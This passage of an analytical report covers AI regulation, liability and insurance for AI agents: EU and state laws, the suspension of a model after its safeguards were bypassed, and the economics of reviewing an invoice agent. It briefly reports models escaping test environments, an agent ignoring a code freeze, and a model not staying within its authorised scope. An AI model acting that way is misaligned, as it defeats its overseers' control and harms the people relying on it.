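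The companies may have a good defence. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers disagree about the AI Act's scope, and some think it covers only models already on the market, which would exclude one that escaped during testing. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official as saying that the rules don't apply during testing, but do apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Bloomberg's sources suggest another argument against the companies, that the incidents show a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the Commission wins on either point, the AI Act will cover a kind of accident that product liability law mostly misses.

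According to AWP's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for digital policy, thinks developers' warnings about their own products may be marketing, but she also thinks a company that calls its system very dangerous shouldn't put it on the market. Her position is reasonable, but it gives developers a reason to say less. Securities law encourages them to disclose more by penalising omissions from a prospectus.

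### Yearly audits in Illinois

On 6 July 2026 Illinois became the third state, after California and New York, to impose safety and transparency duties on large AI developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Its law, SB 315, is the first in the country to require these developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The law firm Cooley (2026) sees this as a shift from asking developers to document their risk management to asking them to show that it works.

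The audit rule applies to developers that earned more than $500 million in the preceding year (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*), but the audits start on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer passes the revenue threshold (*Illinois advances AI safety bill with new oversight requirements*).

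Each developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and update it every year. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* notes that the framework must cover the developer's internal use of its models as well as the products it sells. The auditor checks compliance with the law, which is different from testing whether an agent is safe. A developer with an undemanding framework might pass the audit more easily than one that had promised more.

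Critics in the Illinois legislature questioned whether the auditors would be qualified. CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* quotes the Senate's Republican leader, John Curran, who saw nothing in an early version of the bill to stop "my next-door neighbor" from being an auditor. Lawmakers then clarified who qualifies. TechNet, an industry group, still objected that the law would make private companies reach highly subjective conclusions about safety. That is a fair criticism of a young profession. Financial auditors also make subjective judgements, but they have had a century to agree on how to make them.

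The penalties are small for the largest developers. Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports a maximum of $3 million per violation. Anthropic took in that much about every 24 minutes in the third quarter of 2026. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, and it gives victims no new right to sue. The published audit results may matter more than the penalties, because buyers, insurers and victims' lawyers can read them.

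### Whether verification changes liability in California

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two related bills in September 2026. CIO Dive reports that AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence, and that SB 813 sets out how outside organisations can assess AI systems. *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments*, from the law firm Wiley, says that a state agency will decide how to select and regulate those organisations. Neither summary describes an Illinois-style requirement for developers to hire an auditor or verifier.

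An early version of SB 813 offered developers much more. Pillsbury, another law firm, advised clients that certification under that version might give them an affirmative defence, which can defeat a claim even if the victim's account is true. The published summaries of the signed law don't mention this defence, so developers shouldn't count on it when they estimate their liability.

The defence would have been valuable to the companies behind an AI agent. If an agent has a 1% yearly chance of doing $10 million of harm to outsiders, a certificate that blocked all the outsiders' claims would save those companies up to $100,000 a year on average, and the victims would bear the losses instead. Vendors would also have had a strong reason to look for the most lenient verifier.

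Even without a special defence, verification can affect a lawsuit. A developer accused of negligence could use a good report as evidence that it took reasonable care. A victim could use a bad one to show that the developer knew about a problem and did nothing. Outside verification should make it legally riskier to ignore a known flaw, if the victim's lawyers can get the report.

### Promises at the White House

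On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed an accord on AI. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Trump called the accord morally binding, but no court can enforce it.

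Insurance could give it some force if insurers use internal safety reports to deny directors and officers (D&O) cover, as David Sacks suggests in a post that Hindustan Times describes. Insurers commonly ask about known problems before they sell such a policy, and some policies exclude claims arising from those problems. An internal report would help prove what the executives knew and when.

The threat is weaker for executives at the richest companies. A developer usually pays its executives' legal costs and then claims the money back from the insurer. Executives have to rely on the insurance when the company is bankrupt or when the law forbids the company to pay, as sometimes happens when shareholders sue on its behalf. The threat also depends on the insurer finding the report.

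The table separates legal duties from promises.

| Measure | Legal force | Direct penalty |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Binds developers | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, and possible withdrawal |
| Illinois SB 315 | Binds large developers, with audits from 2028 | Up to $3 million per violation |
| White House accord | None | None |
| A developer's own limits on access | Usually none | Usually none |

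A developer's promises can become legal duties. The European Commission must consider a developer's commitments under the EU's voluntary code of practice when it sets a fine. Under California's SB 53, a large developer that wrote a limit on access into its published framework could break the law by ignoring that limit, though it could still revise the framework.

### Eighteen days without Fable 5

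The US government has already forced a leading model off the market. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, it received an export control directive, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The directive barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign staff, from both models, whether they were inside or outside the United States. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* reports that a US official confirmed the order came from the Commerce Department.

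Anthropic cut off Americans, which the government's order didn't require, because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time. A developer that already verified its customers could have kept selling to some of them.

A report by researchers at Amazon, a shareholder in Anthropic and one of its main suppliers of computing, prompted the order. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards and made it identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. In its first statement, Anthropic had mentioned only "previously known, minor vulnerabilities".

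Anthropic argued that the danger was slight. It tested eight other models, including some much weaker ones, and says they could all produce the same exploit. If so, the suspension took little away from attackers. But this account comes from a company that was losing sales, and the government's letter gave no details of its concern. Officials may also have worried less about what the researchers had found than about what the next bypass might expose. Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic considers better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.

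Anthropic trained a new filter that it says blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. The filter also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Government researchers tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day after 18 full days off sale.

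Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards than Fable 5, returned first, when the government approved it for a group of US organisations on 26 June. This order makes sense if the main concern was who used the model, because those organisations were known, whereas anyone could be a Fable 5 customer.

Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* criticises the lack of a set process for government approval. Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, have since proposed scoring a bypass on four questions:

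- how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it works for
- how much effort it takes to turn into a real attack
- how easily other people could find it

On Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on the first question because other models could do the same. An agreed scale would help developers predict when a regulator will act, but this scale comes from companies that regulators would judge by it.

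### One model sold as two products

A developer can sell a dangerous capability to a few customers and still earn money from everyone else. The developer of Mythos 5 and Fable 5 offered Mythos 5 only to trusted partners, for defending computer systems, and put Fable 5 on general sale. Filters on Fable 5 redirect risky cybersecurity requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

The filters are designed to block some requests that are probably harmless. This safety margin means that an attacker who gets slightly past the filter usually reaches something that wasn't dangerous. Anthropic made the margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. As a result, customers have more harmless requests refused, and programmers who do legitimate security work are affected most.

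OpenAI similarly limited access to GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Axios, in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), reports that only a small group of testers would get its full cyber capabilities. The version on general sale refuses advanced cyber requests. OpenAI and Anthropic set these limits themselves, so they could also relax them. The US government has also asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to vetted partners, according to Sobhan (2026) in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*.

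Selling in tiers is cheaper than withholding a model altogether, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, but it depends heavily on the safeguards. If somebody found a way past all of Fable 5's filters at once, every customer could have something close to Mythos 5. Anthropic says nobody had found such a method by the end of June, but expects that someone eventually will.

### Delay compared with a fine

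The cost of the Fable 5 suspension isn't public, so the table uses a hypothetical product that earns 10% of Anthropic's reported third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion, or $1.68 billion over 92 days. The table compares the lost revenue from 18 days off sale with the largest fine the EU could impose.

| | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 18 days off sale | $1.68 billion × 18 ÷ 92 | about $330 million |
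| Maximum fine on 2025 revenue | 3% × $4.6 billion | about $138 million |
| Maximum fine on revenue for January to September 2026 | 3% × $33 billion | about $990 million |

Based on 2025 revenue, the delay costs more than twice as much as the fine. But the Commission can't realistically finish a case before the end of 2026. If "preceding financial year" means the year before the decision, as it does in EU competition law, any fine in 2027 would depend on 2026 revenue. The maximum would then be at least $990 million, which the product earns in 54 days.

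The $330 million probably overstates the loss, because some customers would switch to another Anthropic model and others would wait. If half the revenue came back, the suspension would cost about $165 million. Anthropic would save little on computing, because much of that cost is fixed.

A restriction in Europe alone would also cost Anthropic less than a worldwide one. If the EU accounted for 20% of the product's sales (an assumed figure), Anthropic would lose about $3.7 million in sales a day. Those losses would take about nine months to equal the $990 million fine.

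Suspending a model also costs its customers money. If the invoice company's agent ran on a suspended model, people would have to handle about 9,900 invoices in 18 days, at an extra cost of about $54,000. The company would need to find those people, and it probably could not recover the cost from its vendor. A buyer can reduce this risk by testing a second model in advance, although a trial like the first one would cost another $25,000.

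### Whether access rules reward safety

The case for access rules is that they can make a developer pay for risks to outsiders before anyone gets hurt. They also work against a developer too poor to pay damages, since it still wants to sell its product. How strongly they encourage safety depends on how much a safeguard changes the regulator's decision:

value of a safeguard to the developer = fall in the chance of suspension × cost of a suspension

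If better filters cut the chance of a $330 million suspension from 30% to 10%, they are worth $66 million to the developer. If the chance is 20% with or without them, because the decision depends on something else, the filters don't reduce the expected loss from suspension. The developer would have just as much reason to fear suspension, but the threat wouldn't make the product safer.

The suspension of Fable 5 led Anthropic to improve a filter and to promise the government earlier access to new models. But Anthropic says it had doubled the staff working on these safeguards before the launch, and that outside testers, including the US government, had spent thousands of hours attacking them. Fable 5 still went off sale, while weaker models that could do the same thing stayed on sale. A rival might conclude that it should avoid attention rather than invest in filters.

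It isn't clear that politics played a part. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, describes the outcome as a "fragile truce" between the company and the Trump administration. The two had been in court since March over Anthropic's limits on military use. But Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding, and the government's request to OpenAI suggests it wasn't singling out Anthropic. Written reasons would have made the question easier to answer. The EU faces a similar suspicion, because President Trump accuses it of using its technology laws to target American companies.

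The argument that these rules favour large companies is partly right. If an audit cost $2 million (again an assumption), it would equal 0.4% of revenue for a developer that earned $500 million a year and about 0.003% for Anthropic at its third-quarter pace. Illinois exempts developers below the threshold, so the burden is heaviest just above it. Wherever the threshold is set, a suspension is harder on small developers, because a startup with one product would lose all its revenue, while Anthropic could offer its customers Opus 4.8. Large developers also influence the rules. The Illinois legislature amended SB 315 partly to address Anthropic's concerns.

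A regulator can make its decisions more predictable by publishing its tests, giving reasons and allowing an appeal, as Anthropic has asked, but these steps take time. In December the Commission was still considering formal proceedings over break-ins that OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed in July. A dangerous model could do a great deal of harm in that time. The Commerce Department acted three days after Fable 5's release, but on evidence it didn't publish. An emergency order that expired after a week or two unless the regulator gave its reasons would keep most of that speed and limit the harm from a mistake.

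## How much autonomy a seller can offer

Once regulators let a vendor sell an AI agent, the vendor and its customers still have to decide how much the agent may do without asking anyone. Xu and colleagues consider automation worthwhile when its expected benefit exceeds the insurance premium, the cost of controls and the remaining risk. For a company that mainly wants to save labour, more autonomy pays if:

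labour saved > added premium + cost of checks + loss left uninsured

A company should apply the rule to each increase in autonomy, because the last increase may save much less labour and add much more risk than the first. The rule leaves out harm to outsiders that the company doesn't have to pay for.

### The settings a vendor can change

A vendor can sell the same model with more or less autonomy by changing what the agent can access, how much it can spend, whether it can take irreversible actions, and when it has to ask a person.

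Permissions determine which failures are possible. An invoice agent has to read invoices and prepare payments, but it doesn't have to change suppliers' bank details. If it can't change them, a forged email with new details will work only if a person also falls for it. The company's own systems should enforce this limit. A written instruction to the agent is much weaker. Replit's agent, for example, ignored an order to freeze all changes.

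Spending limits reduce the size of a loss. A company needs a limit on the day's total as well as on each payment, because an agent that pays every supplier twice can lose millions through small payments.

A vendor can also restrict the agent to actions that people can reverse. Xu and colleagues score actions from 0 to 1 by how hard they are to undo.

| Action | Score |
|---|---|
| Reading or searching | 0 |
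| Changing a file when the system keeps old versions | 0.10 |
| Adding a database record that staff can remove | 0.20 |
| Deleting something that staff can restore | 0.70 |
| Sending an email | 0.80 |
| Making a payment | 0.90 |
| Deleting something permanently | 1.00 |

These scores are the researchers' judgement, and users can change them. A score of 0.70 seems high for a company that has tested its backups, though PocketOS lost its backups along with its databases. A vendor could make payments easier to reverse by holding each one for a day before the bank sends it. Suppliers would be paid a day later, and the delay would help only if someone checked the held payments.

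The last setting requires human approval for actions above a threshold, such as payments over a certain size. It costs more than the other settings because the company has to pay someone to review each request.

### The invoice company's choice

The invoice company can now compare its options. A person costs $6 an invoice, whether they pay it or review it.

| Who pays the invoices | Cost of people | Cost of agent | Premium | Saving per year |
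|---|---|---|---|---|
| People only | $1,200,000 | None | None | None |
| Agent, no review | None | $100,000 | $554,000 | $546,000 |
| Agent, with review of the largest 5% | $60,000 | $100,000 | $234,000 | $806,000 |
| Agent, with review of every invoice | $1,200,000 | $100,000 | Not included | A loss of at least $100,000 |

The example assumes that reviewing the largest 5% of payments cuts the yearly chance of a severe failure from 1% to 0.2%. The expected loss falls from $200,000 to $120,000 and the capital charge from $160,000 to $32,000, which lowers the premium to about $234,000.

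Removing this review would save the company $60,000 in labour but add $320,000 to its premium, so full autonomy fails the test. Reviewing every invoice isn't worthwhile either, because the company would pay for the agent and save no labour.

The approval step is worth $260,000 a year to this customer. If the customer couldn't add the step itself, a vendor that offers it could charge up to $260,000 a year more than one that doesn't.

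A spending limit would also help. If the bank blocked any loss beyond $5 million, the premium with review would fall to about $194,000 and the saving would rise to about $846,000. This assumes that the company's normal payments rarely reach the limit. If the company paid for ordinary errors itself, it would save another $54,000 with or without review, so this doesn't affect which option is best.

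### What would reverse the ranking

Human review would still save the company money if the reviewers were less effective than the example assumes. For every 10% they cut from the chance of a severe failure, the premium falls by $40,000, so the $60,000 review pays for itself if it cuts that chance by more than 15%. Each review could also cost more. At an 80% reduction, the company could pay up to $32 a review before full autonomy became cheaper.

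The answer depends much more on the original 1% chance of a severe failure. If the true chance is below about 0.19% a year, and the insurer knows it, review costs more than it saves. Ten years without a severe failure would do little to show whether the chance is that low.

Having a person review every invoice would save the company more than the 5% review does if the reviewer caught every mistake and each check cost less than about $1.47. A check is unlikely to cost that little when the reviewer has to find the original order and confirm the bank details.

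Reviewers who approve payments without looking would also reverse the ranking. At one error per 10,000 invoices, a reviewer who checks 10,000 payments a year will find about one mistake, and is unlikely to stay alert. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while the safety driver, whose job was to watch the road, was looking at her phone.

If nobody really checks the payments, the risk of a severe failure stays at 1%. An insurer that didn't know this would keep charging $234,000, which leaves $152,000 after expenses and profit to cover expected losses of $200,000. An insurer that found out would raise the premium to $554,000. The company would then save $486,000, which is $60,000 less than with no review at all. The insurer might also refuse a claim if the policy required real checks.

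The company can test its reviewers' attention by planting errors. A hundred a year would reveal far more than the one real error they are likely to see.

### Review triggered by risk

Payment size is a crude way to choose what people review. Xu and colleagues show that a review is worthwhile when the expected loss it prevents is greater than its cost. If a reviewer catches 80% of wrong payments and a wrong payment loses the full amount, the invoice company should review a payment when:

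0.8 × chance of error × amount > $6

With a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, only payments above $75,000 are worth reviewing. For a new supplier with a 1 in 500 chance of error, the threshold drops to $3,750. These thresholds leave out the capital charge, so an insured company should set them lower.

Xu and colleagues tested a similar approach on the same 1,000 real coding runs they used to test their premiums. They intervened in a run if, given its calculated risk, they expected intervening to save more than it cost. The table compares this rule with intervening whenever an agent used a dangerous tool, and with following the advice of a panel of AI reviewers.

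| Trigger | Share of runs with an intervention | Average loss in the worst 5% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | about $11,000 |
| Dangerous tool | 25.7% | $5,018 |
| AI panel's advice | 51.3% | about $3,100 |
| Calculated risk | 18.8% | $3,069 |

Using the calculated risk to decide when to intervene reduced the worst losses by 72%, about as much as the panel did with nearly three times as many interventions. Under the proposed rule, an agent must stop when an action's chance of failure reaches 15% and its irreversibility score is at least 0.5. In the DataSync example, the agent would have had to stop before updating the live database, because the update had a 22.6% chance of failure and an irreversibility score of 0.90.

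The 72% figure doesn't measure how well human reviewers would perform, because the researchers assumed how much loss an intervention prevents. The comparison between triggers is more informative because it uses the same assumptions for each.

Controls increased the share of work worth insuring only in some conditions. When Xu and colleagues gave tail losses a high weight, controls raised the share from 51.5% to 67.5% for simulated runs, but only from 83.6% to 83.9% for real coding runs. With no weight on tail losses, controls reduced both shares because they cost more than they saved.

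### Why a defined role is easier to insure

This trigger, like the premium, needs records of similar work, so Xu and colleagues' claim that insurers can cover only agents in a defined role also applies here. They consider translation, compliance review, coding and audits suitable, but exclude open-ended exploration and agents that improve themselves or set their own goals.

Part of the argument is mathematical. If an insurer records 10 features of each action and the job takes at most 20 actions, its pricing formula uses at most 200 features. Other things being equal, the number of past runs the insurer needs grows roughly in proportion to the number of features. An unrestricted agent can use new tools and take any number of steps, so there is no fixed limit on how many past runs the insurer might need.

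If an insurer used machine learning to reduce an agent's possible actions to a few measurements, Xu and colleagues argue, customers wouldn't know which activities their policy covered, and claims staff couldn't check why the insurer had put a run in a particular risk group. Clear limits on an agent's authority also help define an insured event. Cowbell's policy, for example, covers agents that exceed their authority, which an agent with permission to do anything cannot do.

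The mathematics shows that a defined role makes accurate pricing possible with enough data, but Xu and colleagues accept that it may be possible in principle to predict losses without one. Their argument therefore doesn't prove that an unrestricted agent is uninsurable. Insurers already cover employee theft without a list of everything an employee might do, and they could cover an unrestricted agent in the same way, with a low limit and a high price. The argument better supports the conclusion that a role makes cover cheaper, so a vendor may do better to sell an invoice agent and a scheduling agent than one assistant that does both.

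### Driverless cars and real claims

Driving is a defined role with a long insurance history. It also has actual claims data, which AI agents still lack. Alphabet's Waymo runs taxis with no human driver. Waymo's *New Swiss Re study* (2024) compares the company's liability claims over 25.3 million miles with claims against human drivers, using the reinsurer Swiss Re's data on more than 200 billion miles.

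| Claims over 25.3 million miles | Expected for human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property damage | 78 | 9 | 88% |
| Injury | 26 | 2 | 92% |

Waymo also had 86% fewer property claims and 90% fewer injury claims than newer cars with features such as automatic emergency braking. Waymo took part in the study, and its two injury claims were still open at the time. With so few injury claims, the true reduction in them could be as low as about 72%, which would still be a large improvement.

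If a property claim cost $5,000 and an injury claim $30,000, claims would total 4.6 cents a mile for the human drivers and 0.4 cents for Waymo. A single $10 million injury claim would raise Waymo's figure to about 40 cents. The study is therefore good evidence about ordinary claims, but 25.3 million miles is too few to measure very large ones.

Waymo now reports 271.3 million driverless miles to June 2026, with 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers and 95% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death. These figures count crashes, regardless of who caused them, rather than insurance claims. Waymo raises the human rate for injury crashes to allow for crashes not reported to the police. Without that adjustment, the 82% would be about 74%. At the US average of a little over one death per 100 million miles, human drivers would have had about three deaths over that distance, so the record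 still can't show much about the rarest crashes.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers established, did its own study. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) found 68% fewer crashes of the kind people usually report to the police. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) puts the reduction in injury crashes at 81%, based on 736 crash reports from July 2021 to December 2024. IIHS also called for better federal data on automated vehicles.

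The results varied by city. Streetsblog USA (2026) reports 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix and 71% fewer in Los Angeles, but only 35% fewer in San Francisco, perhaps because of differences in which crashes count as reportable. Waymo's own figures for injury crashes show a larger reduction in San Francisco than in Phoenix or Los Angeles. An insurer that based its discount on one city or one measure could badly misprice coverage elsewhere.

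*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) addresses how to price liability when driverless cars start to operate in new conditions. Credibility weighting is a standard method in insurance:

estimated rate = Z × own record + (1 − Z) × starting estimate

Z, the weight the insurer gives to the agent's own record, rises from 0 towards 1 as the insurer gains relevant experience. Suppose the invoice agent starts paying foreign suppliers, and its insurer initially expects three errors per 10,000 invoices. If the agent's early record shows one error per 10,000 and Z is one half, the insurer should charge for two. The premium for the new work would fall as the record grew, which gives the vendor a reason to add tasks gradually.

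### Lemonade's discount for Tesla's software

In January 2026 the US insurer Lemonade announced a lower price for miles that a Tesla drives with its Full Self-Driving software. Bloomberg Government's *Insurer Lemonade Pitches Tesla Drivers Cheaper Rates for FSD Use* (2026) puts the cut in the per-mile rate at about 50%. Lemonade charges its normal rate for miles the customer drives, and gets the mileage directly from the car with the customer's permission. If the normal rate were 10 cents a mile, someone who drove 10,000 miles a year, 6,000 of them with the software, would pay $700 instead of $1,000. The insurer started in Arizona and has since added Oregon, Indiana and Colorado, according to EMARKETER's *Lemonade’s Tesla discount tests a new model for auto insurance*.

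The price of Lemonade's Tesla insurance changes with how much autonomy the customer uses, and an AI agent's insurer would ideally price the same way. However, according to Insurance Business' *Lemonade expands Tesla FSD insurance to Colorado*, the discount is based on Lemonade's interpretation of Tesla's own safety data. Drivers also choose when to use the software. If they use it mostly on motorways, and a motorway mile is half as risky as a city mile for any driver, the software could appear to cut the risk by up to half even if it made no difference.

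The driver also has to supervise the software, so the discounted rate covers a person and a machine together and isn't evidence of what unsupervised driving would cost to insure. Supervision doesn't always protect the maker from liability. In August 2025 a Florida jury put most of the blame for a fatal 2019 crash on the driver but still ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million. The crash involved Autopilot, Tesla's older driver-assistance system.

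### Makers that accept liability

Some carmakers have accepted responsibility in advance, but only in narrow conditions. Mercedes-Benz said it would take responsibility for crashes caused by its Drive Pilot system, which lets drivers take their eyes off the road. Drive Pilot works only on certain motorways in suitable weather, at up to 95 km/h in Germany, and the driver has to take over when asked. In January 2026 Mercedes left it out of the updated S-Class, reportedly because demand was weak and costs were high. The Chinese carmaker BYD promised in July 2025 to pay for losses caused by its automated parking in China. Most of these losses are small because parking accidents happen at low speed.

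An AI vendor could make a similar promise. If nobody reviewed the invoice agent's payments, raising the liability cap from $100,000 to $10 million would add 49.5 cents an invoice to the vendor's expected costs. If the promise applied only while people reviewed the largest 5% of payments, and this cut the severe risk by 80%, the increase would be about 10 cents. The vendor would need logs to show whether the customer had met that condition. As Drive Pilot shows, customers might not pay for a promise with so many conditions.

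### A model that exceeded its limits

Such promises, like the discounts for a defined role, depend on the agent staying within its limits. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

An agent that rarely exceeds its authority may look acceptable to one buyer but be a serious problem for the seller. Suppose the agent does so once in 100,000 tasks. The invoice company would see about two cases a year, while a developer whose customers ran 10 million tasks a day would see about 100 cases a day. Because those customers would have given the agent access to very different things, the developer would have no good way to estimate the largest loss.

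OpenAI might have sold the model for a few roles with strict technical limits. But its customers would then have relied on those limits to contain a model that didn't reliably stay within its authority, and OpenAI's agents had already escaped from test environments meant to hold them. Holding the model back was reasonable, even if some customers could have used it safely.

In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, Harrison Rolfes of the research firm PitchBook describes rogue AI as an operational risk that grows as agents get more autonomy and access to real systems. He advises investors to watch whether stronger safeguards could delay products or limit how Anthropic earns money from its most capable models. GPT-6.1 Astra, a competitor's model, is an example of safeguards having such effects.

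### Whether liability and insurance hold autonomy back

Trout and colleagues argue that companies will adopt agents more slowly if insurers don't cover them. Their best evidence is the survey in which about 60% of business leaders said they had deliberately slowed their use of AI. That shows that fear of errors affects adoption, but not that missing insurance was the reason, since a more reliable agent might have reassured the same people without insurance.

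Trout and colleagues report an estimate by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance, that about $200 billion of US economic output over ten years depends on insurers. The company started from the International Monetary Fund's forecast that AI could add 5.4% to US output in ten years, or nearly $2 trillion, then reduced the country's score for AI readiness. That score reflects factors such as skills and digital infrastructure, so it is a poor measure of how much insurance matters.

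Other evidence suggests that companies aren't waiting for insurers. Trout and colleagues report that business spending on the most advanced AI rose by more than 300% in 2025, while only one in five companies in a Deloitte survey said they had a mature system for governing autonomous agents. Some of that spending went on tools that people supervise closely, so it doesn't measure autonomy directly. Some companies may also not realise that their old insurance policies leave them uninsured.

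Going without insurance at full autonomy would leave the invoice company about $354,000 a year better off on average, and a company that could easily survive a $10 million loss might reasonably accept the risk.

A bookkeeping firm that pays the same 200,000 invoices with its clients' money has less reason to pay for review, because it has only $3 million of its own and can't lose more than that.

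| Who faces the severe failure | Yearly benefit from cutting its chance by 80% | Worth $60,000 for review? |
|---|---|---|
| Uninsured firm with $3 million | $24,000 | No |
| Uninsured company able to pay $10 million | $80,000 | Yes |
| Insured company | $320,000 | Yes |

The insured company has the strongest reason to use review. The uninsured firm with little money would choose full autonomy, and its clients would bear most of a large loss. Insurance would probably make that firm's agent less autonomous, but it might persuade a nervous company to start using an agent.

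The firm's clients could require proof of insurance before letting it pay their bills. Trout and colleagues note that financiers won't lease aircraft to airlines without adequate cover. An airline that wants to fly leased planes has to buy insurance, even if it is willing to take the risk itself.
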